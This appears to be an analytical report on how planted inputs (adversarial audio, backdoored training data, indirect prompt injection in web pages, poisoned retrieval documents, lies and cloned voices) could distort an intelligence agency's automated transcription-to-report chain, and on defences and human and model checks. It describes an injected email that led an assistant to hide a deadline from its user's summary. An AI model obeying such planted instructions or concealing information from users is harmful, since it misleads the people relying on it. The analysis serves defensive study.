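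Planting a long sentence in a recording can also stop voice-matching software from recognizing the speaker. Dar, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Phonetics on Speaker Identity in Adversarial Voice Attack*, altered recordings of 109 people so that DeepSpeech would write one of 16 texts. They then tested whether voice-matching software still recognized the speakers, at a setting that wrongly matches one in a thousand strangers. It always did when the planted text was "yes" or "open the door". With a 19-word sentence, one program recognized only 44% of the speakers and another 72%. If an agency compares voices, planting a false transcript as long as the sample call might trigger a warning that the speaker is not the usual man, though Dar and colleagues chose their long sentences to be full of difficult sounds.

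Wen and colleagues also describe backdoor attacks, which start before the model is trained. The attacker adds recordings that contain a trigger sound and a false label to the training data. The finished model works normally until a recording contains the trigger. This is a reason to be careful with data and models from third parties. A caller would find it much harder to do this through his own intercepted calls, at least if the agency's linguists write the transcripts used for training.

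### Defences, and attackers who know about them

The simplest defence is to process the sound before recognition, hoping to destroy the attacker's noise but keep the words. *Isolated and Ensemble Audio Preprocessing Methods for Detecting Adversarial Examples* (2018) proposed using speech codecs such as Speex and Opus, which are designed to keep voices clear. *MP3 Compression To Diminish Adversarial Noise in End-to-End Speech Recognition* (2020) found that MP3 compression removed some of the errors.

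Sadasivan and colleagues tried similar steps on their "Hey Qwen" noise after it had passed from the laptop to the phone. Changing the sampling rate by 20% defeated it completely. EnCodec, a neural codec that learned from data how to compress sound, did the same at every setting. Noise-reduction software worked at full strength but failed completely at three-quarters strength.

Prescott and colleagues made the most informative comparison by running attacked recordings through several codecs. They calculated the noise separately for Whisper and wav2vec 2.0, another public recognizer, with the 0.1% limit.

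| Processing before recognition | Word error rate, Whisper | Word error rate, wav2vec 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.5% | 10.1% |
| MP3 | 19.6% | 17.5% |
| Opus | 19.2% | 16.7% |
| EnCodec | 10.5% | 5.7% |
| Mimi (another neural codec) | 8.9% | 5.2% |

On clean audio the error rates were 5.3% and 3.9%, so Mimi undid most of the damage. MP3 and Opus halved Whisper's errors but left wav2vec 2.0 with more errors than the attack alone had caused. Heavy compression probably caused this by damaging the speech itself. A heavily compressed phone line may therefore block an attack and still produce a poor transcript.

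These codec results assume that the attacker doesn't know about the codec. When Prescott and colleagues included the codec in calculating the noise, the settings that had looked best lost most of their advantage. Sadasivan and colleagues similarly found that shifts in time defeated their noise unless they allowed for the shifts when calculating it.

Training on altered recordings gives more lasting protection. Nafez and colleagues' version lowered the error rate under attack from 92.6% to 27.8%, but raised it on clean speech from 16.4% to 18.9%. They also tested it against an attacker who knows the method and uses it to train a copy of the protected recognizer on other data. On Polish and Portuguese, attacks built on the public model produced error rates of 17% to 33%, while attacks built on the copy produced rates of 37% to 49%, still far lower than with no defence.

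A defense that takes less computation is to vary the model's numerical precision. Computers can store a model's numbers in 32 bits or in either of two common 16-bit formats, and each format rounds the calculations slightly differently. Pizarro, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026), in *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)*, found that the format hardly affects the transcription of clean speech, but that noise calculated for one format often fails in another. When they picked the format at random for each recording, between 12% and 66% of the attacks failed to produce their exact target sentence, depending on the recognizer and the attack.

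However, an attack that misses the exact sentence can still come close. For one recognizer, 39% of the attacks missed, but the transcripts differed from the attacker's text by only 11% of the words on average. A transcript that close would still mislead an analyst, unless the lost words were the important ones.

The formats are more useful for detecting attacks. Pizarro and colleagues transcribed each recording in all three formats and measured how much the transcripts disagreed. They scored this method by the probability that it ranks an attacked recording as more suspicious than a clean one, where 0.5 is guessing. The scores were between 0.91 and 0.98 on two types of recognizer, but only 0.77 to 0.86 on Whisper.

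In another test, attackers calculated the noise for all three formats at once. Every attack succeeded, and the alarm's score fell to about 0.48. Adding a second detector, which uses the recognizer's uncertainty, did not stop these attackers, but they had to add much more noise. In the strongest combination, the noise was nearly as loud as the speech or slightly louder.

Pizarro and colleagues count this as a success because a person would hear the noise. That is reasonable for a voice assistant whose owner is in the room, but an intelligence cascade often has nobody listening, and loud noise on a phone line is not very suspicious anyway.

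### Lying on the telephone

A speaker who thinks an agency is listening can also lie, for example by saying that Yusuf is bringing fifteen pumps to Karim's warehouse on Thursday when there are no pumps. The defences above would not catch this, because they are designed to detect audio that produces the wrong text, and this transcript would be accurate.

Intelligence services planted false messages for enemies to intercept long before speech recognition. In 1942, American codebreakers suspected that "AF" in Japanese messages meant Midway, so they had the base report by unencrypted radio that its water plant had broken down. The Japanese intercepted the message and soon reported that AF was short of water, which confirmed the guess. The Japanese operators had copied the message correctly, so better equipment would not have helped them.

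Voice-cloning software extends the method to people who have said nothing. Someone with recordings of Karim could make him appear to order the pumps himself. The caller would still need a phone that the agency associates with Karim, or some other way to convince it that he was on the line. If the copy is good, voice-matching software would wrongly identify the voice as Karim's. Detectors of synthetic speech are the obvious defence, but *Practical Attacks on Voice Spoofing Countermeasures* showed that they can be attacked too.

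| | Altered sound | False statement | Copied voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the deceiver need to know about the recognizer? | Yes, or have a closely related model | No | No |
| What has to survive the phone line? | A precise pattern of noise | The words | The words and the likeness of the voice |
| What does a linguist hear in the recording? | The true words | The false words | The false words in a familiar voice |
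| Would a better recognizer help? | Probably | No | No |
| What could expose it? | Listening, or a second recognizer | Evidence from outside the call | Outside evidence, or a detector of synthetic speech |

The one real advantage of altered sound is that the two men can tell each other the truth while the machine writes something else. But they could get much the same result from an agreed code word, without any calculation or noise on the line. For planting a false story, lying is easier and more reliable, and it still works if a linguist plays the recording.

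Lying also creates difficulties for the speakers. The second man must either be in on the story or believe it, and if he believes it, he may clear space in the warehouse for pumps that are not coming. Both men have to remember on later calls what they are supposed to have delivered. If the agency is watching the warehouse on Thursday, it will see that no pumps arrive.

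## Can one planted input distort a finished report?

A planted input is anything, such as a call, a web page or a radio message, that somebody places where an agency will collect it in order to mislead the agency. It distorts a finished report if the report's judgment would have been different without it. For example, suppose a caller invents a delivery. A report that mentions the call, attributes it to one unconfirmed speaker and gives it little weight is not distorted in this sense.

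Suppose the two men on the sample call know an agency is listening. They have no pumps, and they want the agency to watch Karim's warehouse on Thursday while something happens elsewhere. Their plan works if six premises hold.

| Premise | For the false call | Reason to doubt it |
|---|---|---|
| The agency collects the input | It records this phone | The men can't know which phones it records |
| Triage lets the input through | The call matches a list of interests | Most calls match nothing |
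| Transcription and translation keep the meaning | "Pumps", "warehouse" and "Thursday" come out right | Recognizers do badly on telephone speech |
| The content enters the database or a summary | Extraction records a delivery | Summaries leave out most of what people say |
| Other sources don't outweigh it | Nothing on file contradicts the delivery | Agencies often have several sources |
| Nobody checks it in time | The report goes out before anyone tests the story | Agencies review their reports |

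If all six hold, the report is wrong, so anyone who thinks a single input can't distort it has to reject at least one of them. Each is easy to doubt as a general rule, but a deceiver needs all six to hold in only one case.

### The evidence for each premise

The men can't make the agency record their phone. It is easier to get a page on the open web collected, because a service that collects pages in bulk will sooner or later reach it. Some pages already contain hidden instructions, text that tells a language model what to do and is usually placed where a human reader won't see it. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection. Khodayari and Acharya (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed about 15,300 cases on 11,700 pages, or roughly one address in 100,000. About 70% were in parts of the page that a browser doesn't display, and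 a few recurring templates accounted for most of the cases. The study was not about intelligence agencies, but at that rate an agency that collected a million pages at random would pick up about ten with hidden instructions.

Triage is a weaker barrier than it looks. FBI linguists never heard 30% of the audio that the Bureau collected after September 2001, and a planted message does no harm if nobody hears it. But people write planted messages to attract attention. If the men guess correctly that the agency is interested in Karim, naming his warehouse is enough to set off the alert on place 31.

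A planted input can also keep other information from reaching the reader. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a user asks an AI assistant to check for urgent email. A marketing message in the inbox contains an instruction to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. When the attack worked, the user received a normal-looking summary that didn't mention the deadline.

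In earlier tests, a modern recognizer got about half the words wrong on Arabic telephone calls, but this is weaker evidence against the third premise than it seems. Those speakers were talking to friends and family, while people who want a machine to understand them can speak slowly, choose common words and repeat the important ones. A planted web page doesn't need speech recognition. Adversarial audio is much less likely to work, because a precise pattern of noise has to survive the phone line.

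A summarizer that turns forty calls into one paragraph will probably drop any particular call. The false delivery is more likely to enter the database, because extraction records it without weighing its importance against the other 39 calls. Hidden instructions are one way to make a summarizer more likely to include it. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) describes how, in March 2023, the researcher Arvind Narayanan showed that hidden text on a personal web page could make Microsoft's Bing chatbot give false information. Job applicants later hid text in résumés to deceive screening software, and some researchers hid it in manuscripts to steer AI reviewers.

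Measured success rates for hidden instructions vary widely. *Decoding Latent Attack Surfaces in LLMs* (Verma and Yadav, 2025) tested two fairly small language models on summarizing 140 web pages that contained such instructions. The instructions affected 29% of the summaries by Meta's Llama 4 Scout and 16% of those by Google's Gemma 9B. One successful instruction told the model to write like a pirate. A change of style is easy to notice, so the figures probably overstate how often such a page could get a false fact past a reader.

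Dziemian and colleagues ran a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. The success rate ranged from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The task was harder than changing a summary, because in most scenarios the model had to take a harmful action and conceal it in its reply. But the competitors could see the conversation they were attacking and knew exactly which action to aim for, so Dziemian and colleagues regard their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. Neither study used transcripts of speech.

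Whether other sources outweigh the planted one depends on how many of them there are. This matters especially for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system searches a document collection for the texts most similar to a question and has a language model answer from them. Zou and colleagues published an attack in 2025 in which each planted text had one part to make the search return it and another to give the model the false answer. According to *TRIS* (2026), a paper on defences, five such texts per question were enough for the attack to succeed more than 90% of the time.

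*ToxicRAG* (2026) limits the attacker to one document per question and distinguishes two steps in a successful attack. The search must return the document, and the model must then adopt its claim. Genuine documents can interfere with both steps. In *SilentRetrieval* (2026), which also planted one document per question, attacks generally succeeded less often as the collection grew, because more genuine documents competed for a place in the search results.

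People may not spot the planted texts either. Raters in the *SilentRetrieval* study found 14.7% of the planted documents suspicious, compared with 7.3% of the genuine ones. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, but the rate was twice as high for planted documents, so the result doesn't show that readers can't tell them apart.

A Swedish experiment shows how planted text can spread when almost nothing else has been written on the subject. In early 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented an eye condition called bixonimania. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that they put out two blog posts and two research papers that had not been peer reviewed. By April, Microsoft's and Google's chatbots were describing the condition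 as real. At least one of the papers stated that it was entirely made up. *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease* reports that three researchers in India nevertheless cited the papers in a medical journal, which later retracted their article. The team's texts were the only ones about bixonimania, whereas a false claim about conjunctivitis would have had to compete with thousands of genuine pages.

The last premise is that nobody checks in time, and whether it holds often depends on minutes or hours. Officials did examine the intelligence behind the false report on the Chinese ship, but only after aircraft were in the air.

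### Six gates at 0.8

Think of each premise as a gate, and suppose that an input which has passed the earlier gates has a probability of 0.8 of passing the next. The value is invented, and a real one would differ from gate to gate. The chance that a single input passes all six is

0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26.

A deceiver would therefore fail about three times in four. If he makes ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

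1 − (1 − 0.26)¹⁰ ≈ 0.95.

Multiplying the gates is sound as long as each 0.8 already takes the earlier gates into account. The step from one attempt to ten is much weaker, because it assumes that the attempts have nothing in common. If the agency doesn't record the men's phone, all ten calls fail together. Suppose that this is settled once, with a probability of 0.8 that the agency does record it, and that only the other five gates vary from call to call. The chance of at least one success is then

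0.8 × (1 − (1 − 0.8⁵)¹⁰) ≈ 0.78.

If the same circumstances decided every gate for all ten calls, the chance would stay at 0.26.

Repeated attempts also increase the risk of discovery. The chance that a given call gets through the first five gates and then fails a check is 0.8⁵ × 0.2, or about 0.07. Over ten independent calls, the chance that a check catches at least one is 49%. An analyst who catches one false call will probably review the other calls from the same phone.

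The competition results suggest that repeated attempts can work when each takes little effort. For every model, the number of successes rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. If attempts were independent, an attacker with a 0.5% success rate would need about 600 for a 95% chance of at least one success, and one with an 8.5% rate would need about 34. But the competitors could see how the model responded each time and adjust. Someone trying to deceive an agency doesn't see the responses, and although he could publish 600 web pages, he could hardly make 600 phone calls about the same warehouse.

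### Midway's water supply, 1942

The false report about Midway's water plant is a clear case of a planted input that worked, because it confirmed for American codebreakers that "AF" meant Midway. In May 1942 they knew that Japan was about to attack AF, but some officials in Washington believed it was Samoa, Hawaii or the West Coast. Admiral Chester Nimitz could not commit his limited forces on a hunch, according to the NSA's *Water Shortage* (2021).

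The best account of the planning is the historian Frederick Parker's *Revisiting the Dispute over the Identification of "AF" as Midway*, which quotes Donald Showers, then a young officer in the codebreakers' basement at Pearl Harbor. Jasper Holmes, who knew about Midway's water supply from his time at the University of Hawaii, suggested that the island report a serious breakdown of its evaporator. The order would go by undersea cable, which the Japanese couldn't intercept. A colleague predicted that the Japanese station on Wake Island would almost certainly pick up Midway's radio message and inform Tokyo.

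On 22 May the American codebreaking unit in Melbourne published its translation of a Japanese message saying that AF had enough water for only two weeks. The Japanese had matched "Midway" to the right entry in their own list of places, which was what the Americans wanted to see. In an automated chain, this step would be entity linking.

On the American side, the Melbourne unit questioned the water shortage and noted that it had asked Hawaii to check the message, because "if authentic it will confirm identity AF as Midway". The Japanese could not have checked as easily, since only the Americans on the island could have told them about Midway's evaporator.

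Parker had earlier written that no direct evidence of the episode existed, because he had searched Nimitz's files without finding the order to Midway. The account of the planning therefore rests on the memories of people who were there, but the Melbourne translation shows that the Japanese reported the shortage. Neither source shows that the false message changed any Japanese assessment. The Americans didn't need it to, because they only wanted the Japanese to send a report containing "AF". Midway is good evidence that one false message can enter an opponent's reporting within days, but weak evidence that one can change his conclusions.

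### The AP tweet, 2013

At 1:07 p.m. in New York on 23 April 2013, the Twitter account of the Associated Press (AP) reported two explosions at the White House and said President Barack Obama was injured (KQED, 2013). Reuters estimated that the resulting fall in share prices briefly wiped $136.5 billion off the value of the S&P 500 index (KQED, 2013). According to a Bloomberg timeline quoted by TechZone360 (2013), the Dow Jones index fell from 14,697 to 14,549, about 1%, between 1:08 and 1:10, and was back above 14,690 by 1:13.

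Hackers who supported the Syrian government claimed responsibility for this deception, according to eWeek's *AP News Service Hacked, Fake Tweet Says White House Attacked*. They took over an account that people already trusted, so the false message appeared under the AP's name. They did not need to disguise it or interfere with any software that read it.

Checking a second source could have exposed the false tweet almost at once. DW's *Hoax AP tweet causes panic* notes that the message never appeared on the AP's own news wire, which other media use as a source. A program that compared the two would have found the tweet unsupported, although a genuine report might also look unsupported if it reached one channel before the other. Counting how many people repeated the message would not have helped, since the University at Buffalo (2015), in an article about a study of the crash, counts 4,000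 retweets in less than five minutes, all of which had one origin.

It is less certain that software caused the fall. According to the Buffalo article, nobody knows exactly what happened, though many analysts blamed high-frequency traders, whose programs trade automatically on signals from social media. In the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence* (2015), Puong Fei Yeh used the episode to illustrate automated news analysis. If he is right, the case resembles an intelligence chain whose alerts lead directly to action. The AP and the White House denied the story within minutes, which reversed the fall but came too late to prevent it.

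### A greeting and a film

The two newer cases were accidents. In each, a machine turned innocent material into a false claim that nobody had planted.

On 15 October 2017 a Palestinian construction worker posted on Facebook a photograph of himself beside a bulldozer. Facebook mistranslated his Arabic caption, "good morning", as "attack them" in Hebrew and, according to a Haaretz report quoted by Language Log, as "hurt them" in English. Israeli police arrested him on suspicion of incitement. Magid (2017) reports in *Israeli police arrest Palestinian for ‘good morning’ Facebook post* that a single letter separates the greeting from "hurt them" in colloquial Arabic.

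The officers thought the photograph supported the translation because attackers had used bulldozers before. But a construction worker is about as likely to stand next to a bulldozer whether or not he is planning an attack, so the photograph was almost no evidence. No Arabic-speaking officer read the post before the arrest, and the police discovered the mistake only when they questioned him. According to Arab News' *'Good morning' Facebook post leads to arrest of Palestinian* (2017), the police confirmed the mistaken arrest to AFP but would neither confirm nor deny the details in Haaretz. One mistranslated greeting led to the arrest, although no finished report was involved.

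The other case comes from Utah, where police have tried software that drafts reports from body-camera recordings. In December 2025, FOX 13 News' *How Utah police departments are using AI to keep streets safer* reported that one draft described a Heber City officer turning into a frog. A sergeant attributed the error to the Disney film *The Princess and the Frog*, which had been playing in the background. Axios' *How AI turned a Utah police officer into a frog* brought the story to a national audience in January 2026.

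Heber City's police chief had already told the city council a different version in late October, according to The Park Record's *Heber City Police Department test-pilots AI software* (2025). In his version, the officer who turned into a frog was in West Jordan, another Utah town, where the chief's son-in-law worked for the police, and the film was a Harry Potter one. Heber City's trial began only around the start of November. The same thing may have happened twice, but more probably the town and film changed as people retold one story. The original draft might settle the matter, but none of these accounts reproduces its text, and Draft One, one of the two products that Heber City tried, doesn't keep original drafts.

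Either way, the mistake was harmless because it was absurd. If the television had been showing a crime drama, the software could have written that a man in the room threatened to fetch a gun, and an officer reviewing the draft would have found nothing strange in it. The same could happen with an intercepted call made near a television or radio. Heber City evidently didn't see the mistake as a reason to stop. By May 2026, the department was using AI to draft reports in about ten minutes, when they might previously have taken an hour, and officers were reviewing the drafts, according to KPCW's *Heber City police using AI for live translation, report writing* (2026).

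| Case | Deception or accident? | Where the falsehood arose | What it affected | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midway, 1942 | Deception | An American radio message | A Japanese report to Tokyo | No sign that the Japanese found out in time |
| AP tweet, 2013 | Deception | A hacked account | Share prices | Denials within minutes |
| Arrest, 2017 | Accident | Translation software | An arrest | Police questioned the man |
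| Police report, 2025 | Accident | Report-writing software | A draft report | The claim was impossible |

None of these cases is a finished intelligence assessment that went through a full cascade. The sample is also unrepresentative, because it can't include planted inputs that nobody discovered. Midway is included only because the side that carried out the deception later revealed it.

### When one input is enough

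The cases and the planted-document tests suggest that success depends mostly on the last two premises. Suppose the first four still have a probability of 0.8 each, or 0.41 together. On a subject that the agency follows closely, with time to check, the chance that other sources don't outweigh the input might be 0.1, and the chance that nobody checks might be 0.3. The input would then succeed about 1% of the time. On a neglected subject with a report due in an hour, both chances might be 0.9, and the input would succeed about 33% of the time. These values are also invented, but they illustrate how the chance of success can rise without the deceiver doing anything better.

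Rare topics usually have few sources. Yeh writes that American agencies devote most of their collection and analysis to a few countries (China, Iran, North Korea and Russia) and a few topics, such as terrorism, and much less to the rest of the world. A false call about an obscure port may therefore be the only thing on file about it, much as the fake papers were for bixonimania. An AI assistant's search would return the false call first and might return nothing else.

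A short deadline leaves no time to check, and an automatic alert can also remove the analyst's judgment. An analyst who hears that Karim's warehouse is about to receive pumps can ask why two careful men would say so on the telephone. A rule that matches deliveries to place 31 sends the alert regardless. Yeh proposed automating reports on events that produce measurements, such as missile tests, with little human involvement, to free people for subjects that get too little attention. Planting a false story on those subjects would become harder if agencies did move the people there, but easier if they kept the automation and cut the people.

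The effect of a planted input also depends on what analysts already believe. The same call that raised an analyst's estimate of smuggling at the warehouse from 10% to 31% would raise an estimate of 33% to 67%, which counts as "likely" under Directive 203. Curveball's claims about germ weapons were easier to believe because his readers already assumed that Iraq was hiding such weapons.

For the two men, one lie could well produce an alert, and perhaps a car parked outside the warehouse on Thursday. If the agency had good sources around Karim and a day to consult them, the lie would probably not put a false delivery into a finished report as an established fact. It might do so if the agency had first noticed Karim only last week and the report was due that evening.

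## What human and machine checks catch

Each check inside the cascade compares two versions of the same material, so it can find only mistakes the software made between them. The two men's lie about the pumps could pass every check, because the transcript, translation and summary would all match what the men said. Only evidence from outside the call, such as an empty warehouse on Thursday, would expose it.

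| Where the check sits | What the checker compares | Mistakes it can find | Mistakes it lets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio | The recording with the transcript | "Fifty" for "fifteen"; a missing "if the road is open" | Anything that goes wrong later |
| Translation | The transcript with the English | "Engines" for "pumps" | "Fifty", if the transcript already has it |
| Database entry | The fields with the translated sentence and the files on each person | The wrong Karim; an empty condition field | A fluent mistranslation |
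| Summary | The summary with the translations | Merged speakers; hearsay turned into fact | Any mistake already in the translations |
| Alert | The alert with the recording | Any mistake that affects the alert | Calls that produced no alert |

A check on the audio can keep "fifty" out of the database, but it requires a linguist or a second recognizer. A check on the summary is the easiest to staff because it requires only someone who reads English, but it misses every mistake from the earlier stages.

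### Fifty checks on a thousand calls

Suppose an agency intercepts 1,000 calls a day, sends out 20 alerts and can check 50 calls. If each call lasts five minutes, the 50 checked calls contain a little over four hours of audio. That is about a day's work for one linguist under the FBI's planning standard of 1,000 hours a year per linguist. Listening to all 1,000 calls would take about 21 linguists.

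If the linguist picks 50 calls at random, she hears 5% of the calls and will find about 5% of the errors. Suppose five of the 20 alerts are false, and another ten calls should have set off an alert but didn't. The table shows how many of these errors she would find on an average day.

| Plan | False alerts found (of 5) | Missed calls found (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 calls at random | 0.25 | 0.5 |
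| The 20 calls behind the alerts | 5 | 0 |
| Those 20, plus 30 at random from the other 980 | 5 | 0.3 |

Replaying the audio behind every alert takes only 20 checks and exposes all the false alerts. It cannot find missed calls, because they triggered no alerts.

The 30 random checks turn up a missed call on only about one day in four, so they are more useful for measuring errors than for catching them. After 30 days the linguist has heard 900 calls that set off no alert and found about nine that should have. The agency can then estimate that about 1% of the calls without an alert should have had one, and that the true figure is probably between 0.5% and 2%. Finding one missed call can also lead to others. If the recognizer had misspelled the word for "warehouse", a search for the misspelling might find more calls with the same mistake. Calibrated confidence scores would let the agency send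 the linguist to the most doubtful calls instead, but a sample chosen that way would no longer give the overall rate.

These figures assume that she notices every error in the calls she checks.

### How people treat a machine's advice

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines automation bias as a tendency to rely too much on an automated system, even when other information contradicts it. Acting on a false alert is an error of commission, and overlooking a call because the system raised no alert is an error of omission. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a system's advice when it is right.

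Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 people of similar age and education from nine countries. Each person saw pictures of aircraft for a few seconds and decided whether each aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Half of the advice was wrong.

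Of all trials on the easier pictures, including those in which the AI's advice was right, the cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% and the public in 9.0%. When the advice was wrong, the cadets followed it about 8% of the time and the public about 18%, after adjustments for age, sex, skill at the task and knowledge of AI. The adjustment for skill matters because the cadets got 77% of the practice pictures right, while the public got 52%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

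Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that distrust was far more common than over-reliance. The 45% is probably too high. Each person saw five easy pictures, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, so 702 people should have produced about 1,560 trials with AI advice, close to the 1,592 in the analysis. The analysis therefore seems to include people who had already given the answer the AI recommended. If so, someone who was right from the start and kept that answer was counted as rejecting the advice.

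The cadets' result is encouraging, but it may not apply to the people who review intercepts. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". The experiment couldn't test errors of omission, the kind that would leave the ten missed calls undetected. An alerting system should also be right much more than half the time. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made more automation-bias errors when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

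Other military tests found too little trust. In *Black Box Warfare* (2026), 2,015 Israeli military personnel took part in two experiments with a replica of a real targeting system. According to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), they tended to distrust its recommendations, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. Explaining the recommendations reduced this distrust. The abstract doesn't give the size of these effects. The Australian Army Research Centre ran realistic simulations of decisions to use lethal force and concluded that people may give no weight to a decision aid's data.

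Distrusting an automated system can be as dangerous as relying on it too much. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected this and trusted their own judgment instead.

Studies of automation bias may disagree partly because they tested different people. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task. The four that didn't find it all tested experts on work like their own, and when such experts did show the bias, the evidence for it was much weaker. A linguist whose mistake could send someone to prison will probably check more carefully than an online worker. But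 she may also have hundreds of similar transcripts to check, most of them correct, which could make her less careful.

### Checking with the source at hand

In *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, published in the CIA's journal, Pfaff (2026) warns that analysts may give AI-generated assessments too much weight because they sound authoritative. Seeing the source gives readers some protection against this, but readers who see only another model's explanation may be worse off than those with no help.

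In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) recruited 162 Americans online and asked each to judge 15 AI-generated answers to questions about three articles on threatened animals, such as where a study took place or what it found. The researchers made 30% of the answers wrong. One group of 54 could open the whole article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and the third saw a language model's explanation of why the answer was or wasn't correct.

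| What the person could see | Time per correct judgment | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 46 seconds | 74% | 9% |
| Three paragraphs | 33 seconds | 81% | 16% |
| A model's explanation | 25 seconds | 40% | 2% |

(The last two columns are calculated from the study's average accuracy and acceptance rates.) People who saw the explanations caught far fewer wrong answers than those who saw the whole article (by 1.2 standard deviations) or the paragraphs (by 1.8). These are very large effects for an experiment of this kind. All three groups felt about equally sure of their judgments. Their overall accuracy was also similar, at 81% to 86%, because the people with explanations accepted nearly all the right answers.

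If the same rates applied to the 20 alerts, a reviewer who saw the relevant passages would catch four of the five false ones but wrongly dismiss two or three of the 15 real ones. A reviewer who saw a model's explanation would catch two false alerts and dismiss almost no real ones. The kind of help made no clear difference to accuracy on short facts, such as where a study took place. When answers combined several parts of an article, people did best with the whole article. "Fifteen pumps" is a short fact, but a reviewer may need the whole conversation to check that the second man will pay only after he has seen the pumps.

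The test by Irons and colleagues put explanations at a disadvantage, because the model had to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, while readers were told that a different AI would check it. A model told to look for mistakes might help more. But *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review, describes a large experiment with a similar result. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while people who saw citations to sources relied less on wrong answers.

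Links to sources help only if people follow them. In the *VizCopilot* (2025) study, users of a company chatbot checked its responses less when their question felt simple, and they often misjudged which questions were simple. In intelligence work, a date or a quantity may look too simple to check. These experiments also used sources that the readers could understand, whereas an analyst who knows no Arabic couldn't understand a call in Arabic.

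### Models that share mistakes

An agency short of linguists will be tempted to have one model check another. Suppose two models translate the same 1,000 sentences, each gets 100 wrong, and the agency sends every disagreement to a linguist.

If the two models' mistakes are independent, the second model is wrong on about ten of the 100 sentences the first model got wrong. If they choose the same wrong meaning in a third of those, the check misses about three errors. But if sentences that are hard for one model are also hard for the other, the second model might be wrong on 50 of the 100. If they then choose the same wrong meaning 60% of the time, the check misses 30 errors.

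The 50 is an invented figure, but the 60% was measured on exam questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public rankings.

| Ranking | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both were wrong | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
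| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Choosing a second model from another company helps less than one might expect. With accuracy held constant, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only about two percentage points more often than two from different companies on HELM, and about seven points more often on Hugging Face. Accurate models shared more of their errors than weak ones did. So as models improve, a second model may be less likely to catch the few mistakes that remain.

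Kim and colleagues also had some of the models grade the others' answers. A judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would give the same answer itself, so the judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company. They also underrated more accurate models by rejecting correct answers that differed from their own.

Models can choose the same wrong answer more often than random choice would predict because one wrong option is often more tempting than the rest. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore compares each pair's agreement on a question with how often other models choose the same wrong answer to it. This helps in working out why models fail together, but it matters less to an agency, because a check that compares their answers misses a shared mistake whether the models are alike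 or the sentence is misleading.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and three of Anthropic's Claude models on the same difficult science questions. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer more often than their individual answer tendencies would predict. The excess was statistically clear for two of the Claude models but not for the third, which had only 12 questions that both it and GPT-4.1 got wrong. Confidence scores on these shared mistakes were high, about 0.85 for GPT-4.1 and 0.78 for Claude, so a rule that sent only low-confidence answers to a person would have missed many of them.

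Adding more models may not help either. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) tested 37 older models on more than 12,000 questions and found 160 that every model failed. All 37 chose the same wrong answer on one question, and 36 did on six others.

A translation can go wrong in many more ways than the answer to a multiple-choice question, so two translators may make the same mistake less often than these figures suggest. But an ambiguous word may have only two likely meanings, like the Arabic word that can mean either "payment" or the grip of a grenade launcher. If two models both choose the wrong meaning, comparing their translations won't reveal the error. The second model will be more useful if it works from the recording instead of the same transcript.

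### Do linguists gain time or lose skill?

People who disagree about automation generally accept that there are too few linguists. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The False Hope of AI for Warzone Language Needs* (2026) reports that in 2016 the British armed forces had fewer than 500 people with professional-level skill in a foreign language.

The case for automation is that it frees people to work on difficult material. In SCSP's account of its summit, two recently retired CIA executives, Wayne McCool and Bruce Frost, said that AI can sort incoming data and reduce it to a manageable volume. McCool wanted analysts to experiment widely, as long as unrefined output didn't reach policymakers. Frost is now vice president of intelligence at Rhombus Power, which may give him a commercial interest.

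A small German experiment supports part of their argument. In *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence* (Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues, 2025), 29 soldiers had half an hour to answer questions about a 2017 poison gas attack in Syria, using 50 news articles. Fourteen had AI search, automatic summaries and name tagging, and the other 15 had ordinary keyword search. The AI group averaged 18.2 points and the keyword group 11.5, a gap of about one standard deviation.

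The AI group did clearly better on questions with short factual answers. On questions that required an argument or a choice between conflicting accounts, it scored only a little higher, and with 29 people the difference was not statistically significant. If the tool had freed much time for these harder questions, the AI group should have done clearly better on them too. One of the researchers works for Aleph Alpha, a German AI company.

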